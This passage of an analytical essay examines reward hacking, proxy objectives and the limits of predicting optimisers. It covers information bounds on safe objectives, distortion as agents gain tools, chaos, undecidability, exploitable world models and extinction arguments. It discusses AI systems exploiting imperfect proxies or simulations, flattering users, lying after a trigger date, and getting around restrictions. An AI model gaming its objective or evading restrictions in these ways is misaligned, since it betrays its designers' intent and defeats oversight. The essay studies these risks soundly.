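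For finite sets of policies, by contrast, some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal always exists, provided that the frequencies with which the policies take their actions do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition to correct a small oversight in the original result. The existence of such a proxy does not mean a designer can find it. In a toy environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues checked all four deterministic policies and found that any non-trivial simplification of the goal could ignore the difference between exactly one pair of them. The guarantee is more useful when very few policies are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable when the only policies compared are a trusted reference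 and the policy that is best by the repaired proxy.

Errors about the environment can cause the same problems as errors about the goal. A system may plan with a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment behaves, which may rank two policies in the wrong order even if the objective is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such misranking is essentially unavoidable on rich sets of policies, and that there is no matching guarantee for finite sets.

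These theorems are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts every wrongly ordered pair of policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the system is to encounter the pair. It even counts pairs in which the policy that scores low is wonderful. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so the existence of such a policy is no cause for worry. They call their definition "arguably too strict". The impossibility result also doesn't depend on complexity, since it holds in an environment with two states. To support a claim about growing environments, we need a result that quantifies the missing information.

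### Counting the bits

Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much a safe objective must specify. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. The designer sends the system a message about her preferences $r^*$, and the system builds its proxy $\hat{r}$ from that message before it learns how the environment works. The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat{r})$ is the number of bits the proxy carries about the preferences, and a message of fixed length must be at least that long.

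The definition of a catastrophe compares the system's value, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, with the value achievable under two kinds of ignorance. One of these baselines, the *contemporary value* $V_0$, is the best expected value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and stays there, which is useless but safe. In the power-grid case, $V_0$ is the value of the grid as human operators already run it, because an agent that does nothing doesn't change how the grid is run.

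The *primordial value* $\bar{V}$ is the expected value when a fully capable system optimises an objective chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences, such as one made of random numbers. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero in the cases that concern them, since such a system would skilfully rearrange the world for no purpose anyone cares about. A catastrophe is an expected value below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from slightly above $\bar{V}$ up to $V_0$, the value of doing nothing. If the threshold is close to $V_0$, even a system that leaves the designer slightly worse off on average than doing nothing counts as catastrophic.

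The remaining ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Marklund and colleagues write $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ for the attainability of outcome $o$. Their Theorem 1 states that a proxy can keep the expected value at or above the threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2\big)}{\sup_o\, p_{\text{att}}(o)}.$$

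Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the value produced by the arbitrary objective, and the denominator is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The numerator is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$.

Take a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term $\bar{V}+\bar{\sigma}/2$ of 0.01. The KL factor is

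$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

The proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences if no outcome has an attainability above $10^{-6}$, and at least 2.3 billion bits if the limit is $10^{-9}$.

The division by attainability arises because a capable system goes down the proxy's ranking of outcomes until it reaches one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system will typically pass about a million entries first, and the designer cannot tell beforehand where it will stop. The first million entries therefore have to be good on average. Because an outcome picked at random is worth almost nothing, making each entry good takes a couple of bits, or a couple of million bits for the whole list. Marklund and colleagues describe this list as a contingency plan.

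Attainability affects the requirement far more than the KL factor does. Reducing the baseline term from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL factor only from 2.3 bits to about 9, while reducing attainability by the same ratio multiplies the requirement by 10,000. The complexity of the environment affects the requirement through attainability. Suppose each outcome includes some features outside the system's control, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Every additional feature of this kind halves the chance of hitting a particular outcome exactly, and so doubles the requirement.

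| Coin-toss features outside the system's control | Highest attainability (approximate) | Information the proxy must carry, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-3}$ | 2,300 bits (0.3 kilobytes) |
| 20 | $10^{-6}$ | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
| 30 | $10^{-9}$ | 2.3 billion bits (0.3 gigabytes) |
| 40 | $10^{-12}$ | 2.3 trillion bits (0.3 terabytes) |

For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. An outcome there is a whole history of prompts, incoming data and logs, so they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They say the KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome, and if one history in a billion is safe, that takes about 30 bits, however long the histories are.

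When a proxy falls short of the bound, the theorem implies that the resulting value will be below the threshold, averaged over the preferences the designer might have and the environments the system might meet. It can't be used to predict what the system will do. An engineer could know that the grid agent's objective is millions of bits short of the bound and still not know whether the harm will come from loosened safety thresholds, a doctored simulator or something else. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee a value above the threshold either, because the bits may be about the wrong outcomes. The bound also assumes that the system optimises without restraint. In another theorem, Marklund and colleagues show that with suitably limited optimisation pressure, even a very sparse proxy can achieve more than the contemporary value.

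### What the bound rests on

In Theorem 1 the designer's values for different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the system can't infer anything about wet shoes from learning that she hates wet books. Real preferences are not like this, and the difference is large. In the earlier case of fifty independent yes/no features, 51 numbers describe the designer's preferences completely, which takes 510 bits at ten bits per number. A proxy can't carry more information about her preferences than they contain, so a requirement of 2.3 million bits would be impossible to meet, and also unnecessary because 510 bits are enough.

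Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a partial remedy in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells that the system knows in advance. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and values are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but it uses the attainability of the most attainable *cell* instead of the most attainable outcome. They argue that this generalisation would probably not help much. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

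That argument depends heavily on the word "together". Suppose a cell holds a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the attainability of the cell is still $10^{-6}$ and the designer must still specify 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently of one another, at least one of them is attainable 63% of the time, and the bound falls to under 4 bits. Both patterns seem realistic. A customer who wants a parcel delivered dry by Wednesday doesn't care which van brings it or at what minute, and the scheduler can almost always manage one of the many acceptable deliveries. The cheap cures for a disease, by contrast, may all depend on one biological fact, so that either many of them work or none does.

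Nobody has measured attainability for any real system, and it is not obvious how one would, because the number depends on how finely one describes outcomes. A delivery is easy to bring about on a specified day but nearly impossible at a specified millisecond. The coin-toss features in the table raise the requirement only if the designer cares about them in combination with everything else. If she is indifferent to the colour of the next car to pass the depot, outcomes that differ only in that colour can be treated as the same, and the feature adds nothing to the requirement. An environment can therefore become much more detailed without a safe objective having to be any longer. To support the multiplication premise, one would have to show that the environment gains distinctions people care about.

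Two more assumptions by Marklund and colleagues increase how much a safe objective must specify. The first is that the outcomes a system can attain are unrelated to what the designer values. But people have already arranged much of the world to their liking, as Amodei and colleagues noted, so the things they value tend to be within reach. The second is that the proxy is fixed before anyone learns how the environment works, so nearly everything it specifies concerns outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. A designer who already knew which outcomes were attainable could describe her preferences among only those.

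The theorem also covers only objectives that score outcomes. "Do nothing" is a short instruction that keeps the grid at its contemporary value, but it refers to an action. A proxy over outcomes can't express it without describing what doing nothing would lead to in each possible environment. A safe objective must specify so much partly because of this restriction.

### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, count the things an evaluator has to check, which is easier to relate to present-day AI agents. They divide the quality of an agent's work into $N$ dimensions, of which the evaluation covers $K$. Each tool the agent can use, such as a web browser or a payment system, adds at least one dimension, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one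 is a suitable input for the other. With $T$ tools and a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs interacting,

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose all pairs interact ($\alpha=1$), the number of dimensions is no larger than this minimum, and the developer can check $2T$ of them. With 10 tools there are 55 dimensions and 20 checks, so coverage is 36%. With 100 tools there are 5,050 dimensions and 200 checks, so coverage is 4%. For any $\alpha$ above zero, coverage tends to zero as tools are added, provided the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The decline comes later if few pairs interact. If one pair in a hundred interacts, 100 tools give only about 150 dimensions, and the 200 checks can cover them all. With 1,000 tools there are about 6,000 dimensions and 2,000 checks, so coverage falls to a third.

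It is also doubtful that each pair of tools needs a separate check. One realistic task that uses ten tools exercises 45 pairs at once, and software testers rely on this overlap to run fewer tests. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however much the evaluator looked at. That can't be right as stated, because the designer's goal in their own model is a single number, a weighted sum of the $N$ qualities, and an evaluator that reported this number would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the score responds to each quality with the right weight, which a single score may or may not do.

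In Wang and Huang's model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among dimensions. Its weight on a checked dimension is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the designer's true weight, $r_i$ is the evaluator's, and $\lambda$ is now the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the score. Its weight on an unchecked dimension is only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Unchecked dimensions therefore get less effort than the designer would choose, as in the recommender example. They conclude that distortion grows without bound as coverage falls.

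A simple case shows that falling coverage need not do much harm. Suppose all true weights are equal, the evaluator rewards what it checks at the true weights, and quality grows with the square root of effort, which makes the model the same as the recommender example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent achieves 94% of the best possible value at 10 tools and 98% at 100 tools, even though coverage falls sharply, because the few checked dimensions draw little effort away from the rest. An agent that optimizes only the score ($\lambda=1$) drops from 60% to 20%. Falling coverage is therefore dangerous when an agent has learned little of the real goal, but perhaps not otherwise.

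Wang and Huang also claim something that cuts against the whole argument from unpredictability, which is that a developer can compute the direction of the distortion before deployment. They divide the agent's weight on each dimension by the designer's to get a distortion index:

$$D_i = \lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda) \ \text{ if checked}, \qquad D_i = 1-\lambda \ \text{ if not}.$$

Reward models are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how much each quality affects the score, and she can ask experts or users for the true weights. For example, if raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction, and the index will predict flattery.

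The idea is useful, but Wang and Huang's rule that an agent spends too much effort on a checked dimension exactly when $D_i$ exceeds 1 is wrong. The threshold depends on all the dimensions together. Suppose three dimensions have equal true weights and square-root returns, with $\lambda=0.5$, and the evaluator weights them at 100, 10 and 0. The second dimension has an index of 5.5 but gets about 1% of the effort instead of a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the first. In this case, the index still ranks the dimensions from most overserved to most neglected.

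With that repair, a developer could probably foresee some distortions among the qualities she has listed. Every quality missing from her list gets the same index, $1-\lambda$, from which she learns only to expect neglect there. Wang and Huang concede that the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up "quality". They report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring whether unchecked qualities decline.

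### Preferences that generalise

The calculations with $\lambda$ suggest the most serious objection to all of these results, which is that they assume the designer must specify her preferences item by item. A new dispatcher at the parcel company doesn't need such a list. If the company tells him not to leave books in the rain, he will also bring in shoes, passports and birthday cakes, because he already shares most of the company's preferences. The instruction only has to indicate which of them matter for the job.

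Pretrained language models may be in a similar position, since they learn from vast amounts of text in which people praise, complain, make laws and explain what they want. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens (word fragments), at about four bytes each, contains 40 terabytes, or $3.2\times10^{14}$ bits. That is about 140,000 times the 2.3 billion bits that Theorem 1 requires at an attainability of $10^{-9}$, so the corpus would hold enough even if only one bit in 100,000 carried distinct information about what people value. At an attainability of $10^{-12}$, about one bit in 140 would have to carry such information, which is harder to believe.

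This does not refute the theorem, which counts the information in the proxy regardless of its source. But while Marklund and colleagues describe a designer who must provide "a prohibitively large amount of information", if humanity has already written most of it down, the designer only needs to point to it, which can take few bits.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives some idea of how short such a specification can be. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and estimates this length for programs that can use a pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a few kilobytes can be enough for strong performance. At checkpoints taken after pretraining alone, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes,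 and further training brought this below a kilobyte. Three kilobytes is about 1% of the 2.3 million bits in the earlier example.

None of these tasks is about human values, though, and people can usually recognise a good answer in translation or mathematics. A system can also contain information that its objective doesn't use. Scheduling software built on a language model might contain the information that customers hate wet parcels. If its objective is still parcels per hour, that proxy contains only a few bits of information about the company's preferences, and what the model has learned about customers only helps the software find better ways to raise the count.

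A developer can close that gap by making the model's own judgement the objective, for example by scoring each schedule on how pleased the model predicts customers will be. The proxy then includes everything the model has learned about customers. It may be very accurate on ordinary schedules, which would probably be enough if the search were limited to those. But a strong search selects for schedules the model overrates, however rare they are. Training the model on more text may not help much, because people write mostly about situations that have occurred. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before release.

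Generalisation also needs the right notion of similarity, which Theorem 2 assumes the system already has. One order of six books and six orders of one book are the same to a parcel counter but quite different to a customer who has to answer the door six times, and the model needs to have learned that difference from somewhere. People usually notice that a distinction matters when they see a case where it affects the outcome.

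The argument from generalisation therefore counts most against the largest estimates of how much an objective must specify. An objective does not need a separate entry for every possible history of a power grid, and a trained model may already contain most of what it does need. The argument is weaker against errors about unfamiliar outcomes, because even a few of these can matter. A developer can correct such errors only for outcomes that she can foresee, simulate or compute before the system reaches them.

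## Limits on computing the consequences in advance

If the parcel company's engineer could calculate what will happen in the scheduler's first year, she could raise her objections before it starts, without listing everything that could happen in the city. According to the no-shortcut premise, she can't do this reliably, even though she has the scheduler's code, the reward and a good map. The arguments for the premise draw on chaos theory, the theory of computation and a comparison between weaker and stronger minds. Some rest on theorems, but the theorems cover less than people often claim.

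### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, two starting states that differ very slightly lead to histories that soon differ a great deal. If an initial error $\delta$ grows at rate $\lambda$, it reaches about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$. A forecast is useful until the error exceeds the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

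$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses the same formula with an extra constant that depends on the system.

Better measurements help very little, because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of their precision. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 per day, so that errors double roughly every 1.4 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by $\ln(1000)/0.5$, or about 14 days. To get another 14 days, the forecaster has to make her measurements a thousand times more precise again.

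In the pinball game analyzed by Heninger (2023), the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 240 million times, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks themselves. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and no instrument can measure much more finely than an atom.

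In the atmosphere, errors in small eddies also grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each increase in the detail of measurements extends the forecast by less. Suppose that measuring twice as finely extends it by a day the first time, half a day the second time, a quarter of a day the third, and so on. Then no amount of measuring will extend it by more than two days in total. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has a limit of this kind, and the usual estimate is about two weeks.

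That estimate may be too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of past weather out to at least 33 days, after a machine-learning method had adjusted the starting conditions. The method had the later weather on record to fit them to, so the result shows that such starting conditions exist, which is a long way from finding them in time for a real forecast. A second weather model improved less from the same starting conditions, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling faults in the first model. (Researchers also dispute whether such models handle the butterfly effect properly, which is the subject of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026).)

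It is unclear what $\lambda$ would be for a city full of vans, or whether one number could describe the city. But if the city is chaotic, the scheduler can't predict it either. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos in this way to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power.

Critics answered that an unpredictable environment does not prevent skilful action. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the example has no player, so it can't show a limit on anyone's skill. Under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another wrote that a capable planner would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

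The critics seem right about action. Suppose a player can see the ball to within a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, and the error grows fivefold with each bounce. Her error reaches 5 millimetres by the next bounce, but looking again brings it back to 1. Someone predicting the whole game from the launch is wrong by 25 millimetres after two bounces, about the width of a disk. A scheduler that replans every ten minutes can correct itself as the player does. The engineer can't, because she has to approve the software before the days she is trying to predict.

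Chaos limits advance review of a system more than it limits the system itself. A system can steer only towards outcomes it can control, so chaos doesn't explain why it would find harmful outcomes that score well on its objective. Chaos mostly adds accidents, such as a van blocking a street when an ambulance comes.

### What undecidability covers

No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever send a van down a pedestrian street. This follows from a result Alan Turing published in 1936 about the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

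No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a perfect tester existed, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of a program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the result is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester cannot be perfect.

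No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever send a van down the pedestrian street, because such a checker could also determine whether any given program stops. For any program, we could write a wrapper that runs it in isolation and sends a van down the street if and only if it finishes. Checking the wrapper for vans would then reveal whether the original program stops, and Turing showed that no program can determine this in every case. Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

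This means that nobody can build a safety test that always gives the right answer for any optimiser with any objective. But the theorem only rules out a test that works for every program, and the parcel company has only one scheduler. Engineers do prove things about particular programs. They can also use a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" and refuse to release anything it can't clear, though they will then reject some harmless software.

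The theorem also requires programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. Whether a scheduler sends a van down that street in its first simulated year is decidable, because someone can simulate the year and check. Even without a time limit, a closed machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. The question is therefore decidable in principle for real computers, but they have billions of bits, and checking every state would take far too long.

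Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that a generally intelligent system must be computationally universal, meaning that it could run any program given enough time and memory. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there are then true statements that the system's formal framework cannot prove, and they infer that nobody can fully predict or control its behaviour. But universality does not by itself make a system unpredictable. Modern spreadsheet software is also universal, and accountants routinely predict what their spreadsheets will do. Universality means that no general method can answer every question about everything the system might run, but many of those questions still have easy answers.

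In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan bases his argument on testing instead. He compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date and to lie afterwards. Both behave the same way in every test up to that date, so he concludes that no research can tell them apart until it is too late.

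Arvan is right that finite testing can't give certainty, but the argument doesn't establish how probable a failure is. The same reasoning applies to a kettle, which might boil water until a certain date and explode afterwards. People trust kettles because they know what is inside them and have no reason to think any of it depends on the date. A developer understands a language model far less well, so she should have more doubt about it. How much more depends on what she can learn about its training and internals.

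Ganguly claims that no reasoning system can compute how far ahead its own forecasts will hold in *arbitrary* chaotic environments, but only sketches a proof. Even if the claim is correct, a system that knows $\lambda$ for its environment can estimate its horizon from the formula above.

### Processes without a shortcut

A question may be decidable and still have no quick answer. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can learn its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. His best-known example, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is a row of black and white cells called rule 30. At each step, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Otherwise it becomes white. Starting from a single black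 cell, this rule produces a pattern whose central column looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the billionth cell in that column is to compute a billion rows.

In the cellular automaton called rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. The rule produces an intricate pattern from a single black cell, but there is a shortcut for predicting it. The black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so anyone can find the colour of any cell in the billionth row by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, each about thirty digits long. An intricate result is therefore poor evidence that a process is irreducible.

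Complexity theorists have proved that some computational problems have no shortcut that would make them substantially faster to solve, but the proof doesn't establish which natural processes are like this. Wolfram conjectures more broadly that nearly every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other, and hence usually irreducible. In 2019 he was still offering a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing rule 30's central column.

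In *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (2023), Wolfram applied the idea to AI, arguing that the more a system makes real use of its computational abilities, the more irreducible its behaviour will be and the harder it will be to train. If he is right, people can't have the full power of such a system and also foresee everything it will do. He also holds that irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, which are regularities that people can find and use. It is an open question, for cities as well as AI systems, how much of the behaviour people care about falls inside those pockets.

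Approximations may also be hard to assess in advance. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation will be may be to find it and run it. Their example is data compression. Every string of symbols has a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and a shorter program can at best reproduce it with some loss. Nobody can calculate in advance how bad the loss will be at each length.

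Some researchers who describe these limits recommend measuring AI systems first and theorising second, rather than concluding that the systems are unpredictable. They point to scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of smaller models and extended to larger ones. These curves have often worked very well, though they have failed in some settings. They forecast only a model's score, so they can't be used to predict its side effects.

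### Simulating the optimum first

The engineer's most practical option is to build a simulated city, let the scheduler optimise inside it and inspect the result. If she dislikes it, she can change the reward and try again. This will catch many problems, provided that the simulation includes their causes. If it has no rain, for example, she won't see parcels getting wet when drivers leave them outside.

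The scheduler may also do well in the simulation because the simulation is wrong. Suppose simulated drivers never get tired. The scheduler will then find fourteen-hour routes that score well in the simulation but work badly in practice because real drivers get tired. As the previous section reported, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on rich sets of policies, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. As with imperfect proxies, some small change to a policy improves its score in the model but makes the real outcome worse.

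The paper shows that such mistakes occur even among policies within any fixed margin of the best, not only among poor policies that no optimiser would consider. If "best" refers to performance in the real environment, this is not alarming, because two policies within that margin can't differ by more than the margin. The paper also shows that whenever a model misranks two policies, there is a wrong objective that would misrank them in the same way even with a perfect model.

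The paper's most useful result for a developer is about size. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, let $H$ be the effective number of steps that count, and let $d$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. Consider a disagreement in which the model prefers one policy and reality prefers the other, each by at least a certain amount. Rearranging the paper's bound gives the largest possible amount, as a share of the most reward any policy could earn:

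$$\frac{(H-1)d}{1+(H-1)d}.$$

| Largest error in one step | 11 steps | 101 steps | 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A model that is wrong by at most 1% per step is good enough for plans of about ten steps but may be badly misleading over a hundred. To plan ten times further at the same risk, an engineer needs a model ten times more accurate. Added accuracy helps her more than it helps someone forecasting a chaotic system, where ten times the precision extends the forecast by only a fixed number of days. This is because she needs to predict only an average reward, not the exact course of events.

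However, $d$ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those nobody has observed. A simulation tuned on last year's traffic might be accurate to 0.1% on ordinary days and completely wrong about a morning when all two hundred vans converge on one office tower. With $d$ close to 1, the bound allows a disagreement of nearly the whole reward even at 11 steps. If the simulation wrongly predicts a high score for such a morning, a strong search is also more likely than ordinary traffic to produce one.

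The bound describes the worst case, and a typical error may be far smaller. The paper's theorems also cover only fully observable environments with finitely many states. They give no estimate of how often a good simulation leads to a bad result.

### Predicting a more capable agent

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a different argument, which depends on the optimiser's ability instead of the environment. An agent needs a good model of a complex environment to act well in it, and more intelligent agents have better models. An agent's actions depend on its model, so predicting them requires accounting for that model. But a less intelligent predictor has, by definition, a worse model. To predict the stronger agent, its less accurate model would have to reproduce a more accurate one, which the essay calls a contradiction.

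According to the essay, the weaker predictor can't be expected to make up for its worse model by being faster or simpler, because the pressures that make an agent intelligent also make it efficient, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

The argument would rule out predictions that people make all the time about agents more capable than themselves. A chess beginner who sees that White has only one move that gives checkmate can be nearly certain that a grandmaster will play it, but less sure of another beginner, who might miss it. In positions that the predictor can solve herself, greater skill makes a player more predictable. The proof wrongly treats the quality of a model as a single quantity. A model that is worse overall can be just as good on the relevant point, and predicting one action doesn't usually require everything the agent knows.

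A predictor can also find out what a stronger agent will do by running a copy of its program on the inputs it will receive, even if she understands little of how it works. This takes as much computation as the agent needs, and in a city she won't know the inputs, but neither difficulty has anything to do with her intelligence.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a system's specific actions cannot be predicted "precisely and consistently", even when its final goals are known. This definition of unpredictability, published by Mind Matters (2019), allows for statistical predictions that do better than chance. It fits Deep Blue and also a navigation app, whose user knows that she will reach the airport but not which roads she will take.

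The user of a navigation app doesn't mind which roads it chooses, but the people who live on a quiet lane may mind very much if it sends ten thousand drivers past their houses. The effects that an objective omits depend on the system's particular actions, which are the hardest thing for a less intelligent party to predict. So the argument from superior intelligence is strongest when the objective does omit something that matters.

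### Models too rich to solve

Researchers who can't compute what would happen in the real world often study a simpler model of it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask how simple a model can be and still help evaluate the arguments for it.

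Suppose Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other respects. A model can be wrong about many things and still be useful for testing an argument, but it has to include whatever the argument depends on.

The argument about AI has four steps, and each one requires something of a model.

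1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. A model therefore can't treat these concepts as basic building blocks. A world with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be useless, since the difficulty of defining harm has disappeared.
2. An imperfect goal gives the agent reasons to take the environment apart for resources. The model must let the agent modify or dismantle almost anything, which most video games don't.
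3. Enough disruption would kill the people who depend on that environment, so the model needs outcomes that stand for extinction.
4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail. The model must include at least one way around them: other agents who respond flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or dynamics that the designer doesn't know about.

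Someone must also have seriously tried to make the model accurate. To prove anything with it, experts would then have to find strategies for the goals in question and show rigorously that they are near-optimal. Kovarik and colleagues say that this is possible for toy problems and some variants of poker but impossible for the real world. Each of the four requirements makes a model harder to solve, so a model that meets them all may be too hard for anyone to solve. Experiments might be no substitute, since they could require building the very systems whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if extinction from AI is a real possibility, current scientific methods may be unable to reveal it.

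They suggest that the requirements may be incompatible with a solvable model, but don't prove it. They also allow that researchers might divide the question into parts and study each in a manageable model. Some of that work already exists. The end state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example can be calculated by hand, but the example fails the first requirement because well-being is a number from the start. It still shows what happens to an omitted attribute when everything competes for the same resources. No model yet puts the parts together.

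The difficulty is also specific to extreme optimisation. The parcel scheduler can't dismantle the city, for example, so the engineer doesn't need to model that outcome. If she is right about what the software can't do, she can leave a great deal out of her model.

### Predicting patterns without details

The theorems in this section mostly concern worst cases or exact answers, so they may matter little in practice. For example, nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest delivery route quickly, yet routing software regularly produces routes within a few percent of the shortest. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess, where excellent play doesn't require searching the impossibly large tree of moves that perfect play would. They note that showing a task is out of reach in practice would also require proving that it has no good approximate solutions, and theorists know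 much less about that.

Sometimes one can even predict the optimum without looking for it. Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved in 1959 that the shortest round trip through a large number $n$ of random points in an area $A$ has a length of approximately

$$0.71\sqrt{nA}.$$

Later researchers estimated the constant numerically. With 10,000 addresses scattered over 100 square kilometres, the shortest route is a little over 700 kilometres long, assuming the vans can travel in straight lines. Doubling the number of addresses makes it about 41% longer. The engineer can calculate these lengths by hand, although finding the route might take an enormous amount of computing.

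The economist Friedrich Hayek called forecasts of this type "pattern predictions". He argued in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) that they are often the only kind available for societies and other complex systems, and are still scientific because they rule some outcomes out. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he gave the example of a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. To predict the result, an observer would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment, which she can't. But if she knows the rules, she can predict which kinds of action will and won't occur.

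Chaos makes it impossible to forecast whether it will rain in Leeds on 14 July next year. It is still easy to forecast that July will be warmer than January, because the height of the sun determines the average temperature and chaos only causes variation around that average. Human behaviour may be similar. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), chaos could make a particular person's detailed behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, but some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

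These examples are strong evidence that some useful things can be known beforehand. But pattern predictions are less reliable for harms that depend on details, particularly if something selects those details. The route formula assumes random addresses and can't predict which school a van will pass at half past eight. If passing the school saves a minute, the scheduler will send a van past it every morning, and this won't be visible in the average traffic on the city's streets. The scanner flaw in an earlier example was also invisible in the averages.

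A pattern also has to last if it is to be useful for prediction. Unlike the height of the sun, the habits of drivers and customers may well depend on what is being optimised. The company measured those habits before it started using the scheduler, so the measurements may no longer hold.

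## Environments that change in response to the objective

People's habits can change in response to a new policy. Economists encountered this problem decades before AI developers did, and it led to Goodhart's law.

### Monetary policy in Britain

In the 1960s, British data showed a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If it continued to hold, the authorities could control the money supply by changing interest rates. In 1971 they adopted a policy that relied on this relationship, removing the ceilings on bank lending and letting banks compete for deposits. Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

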